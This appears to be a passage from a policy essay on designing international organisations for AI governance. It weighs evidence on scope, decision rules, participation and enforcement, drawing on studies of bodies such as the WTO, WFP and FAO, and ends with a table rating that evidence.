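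Design also determines who can block a decision. The WTO appoints the judges who hear appeals in trade disputes by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. Under the consensus rule, the United States only had to withhold its agreement, though a realist can fairly say that a great power got its way. If a majority could have appointed the judges, the United States would have had to defy their rulings openly or leave the organisation, and either would have been harder.

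The comparisons also provide some direct evidence that power alone doesn't explain the differences between organisations. Sommerer and colleagues controlled for whether an organisation had one major power without a rival, and this made no clear difference to the number of decisions. The WFP and the FAO have almost the same members, so the power of those members can't by itself explain why one performs so much better than the other. But the pair is equally strong evidence against the view that formal structure determines how well an organisation performs.

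Realists are probably right that no voting rule would stop the United States or China from training a model that its government considered vital to its survival. Most decisions have lower stakes, and on many of them a great power would prefer an agreement but fears that the other side will cheat. Better information could then change what it does, even if its power and interests stay the same.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

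None of these samples includes a body that limits AI. Sommerer and colleagues' data end in 2011 and Lall's ratings in 2013, long before governments began to negotiate over frontier models. The organisations they studied also dealt mainly with governments, while most frontier models belong to companies.

How well these findings apply to AI depends on the part of the agreement. An exchange of chips for safety rules resembles trade, because a supplier can stop deliveries to a country that cheats, and trade treaties have the best record. A limit on training resembles arms control, and security treaties were among those without a measurable effect. An agreement that combines the two may do better than the record of security treaties suggests, but no one has tested this.

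The strength ratings in the table are judgements. They take into account the size and consistency of each result, and the risk that it reflects why states chose a design rather than the design's effect.

| Design choice | Direction of the evidence | Strength | How far it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Linked issues helped states reach deals in Davis's and Poast's studies; a wider scope did not clearly change the number of decisions afterwards (Sommerer and colleagues) | Moderate for reaching a deal, weak for later results | Fairly well to an exchange of chips for safety rules; hardly at all to a body for every AI issue |
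| Functions | US regulators with several functions did worse in Carrigan's comparison; international staff with more independence in practice got better ratings (Lall) | Weak, since none of these studies tests whether an international body should combine aid with inspection | Better to training and aid than to inspection |
| Decision rule | More majority voting went with more decisions (Sommerer and colleagues) | Weak to moderate for the number of decisions; no evidence on problems solved | Well to standards, budgets and appointments; badly to limits that the United States or China would have to obey |
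| Participation | Larger negotiating forums went with smaller effects (Poirier and Hoffman) | Weak, because problems that involve every state may simply be harder | Supports starting training limits with a few states; says little about access, which needs many |
| Enforcement | Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement did better, while complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference (Poirier and Hoffman) | Moderate for the direction, unknown for the size | Well if members can withhold chips; poorly against a state that makes its own |
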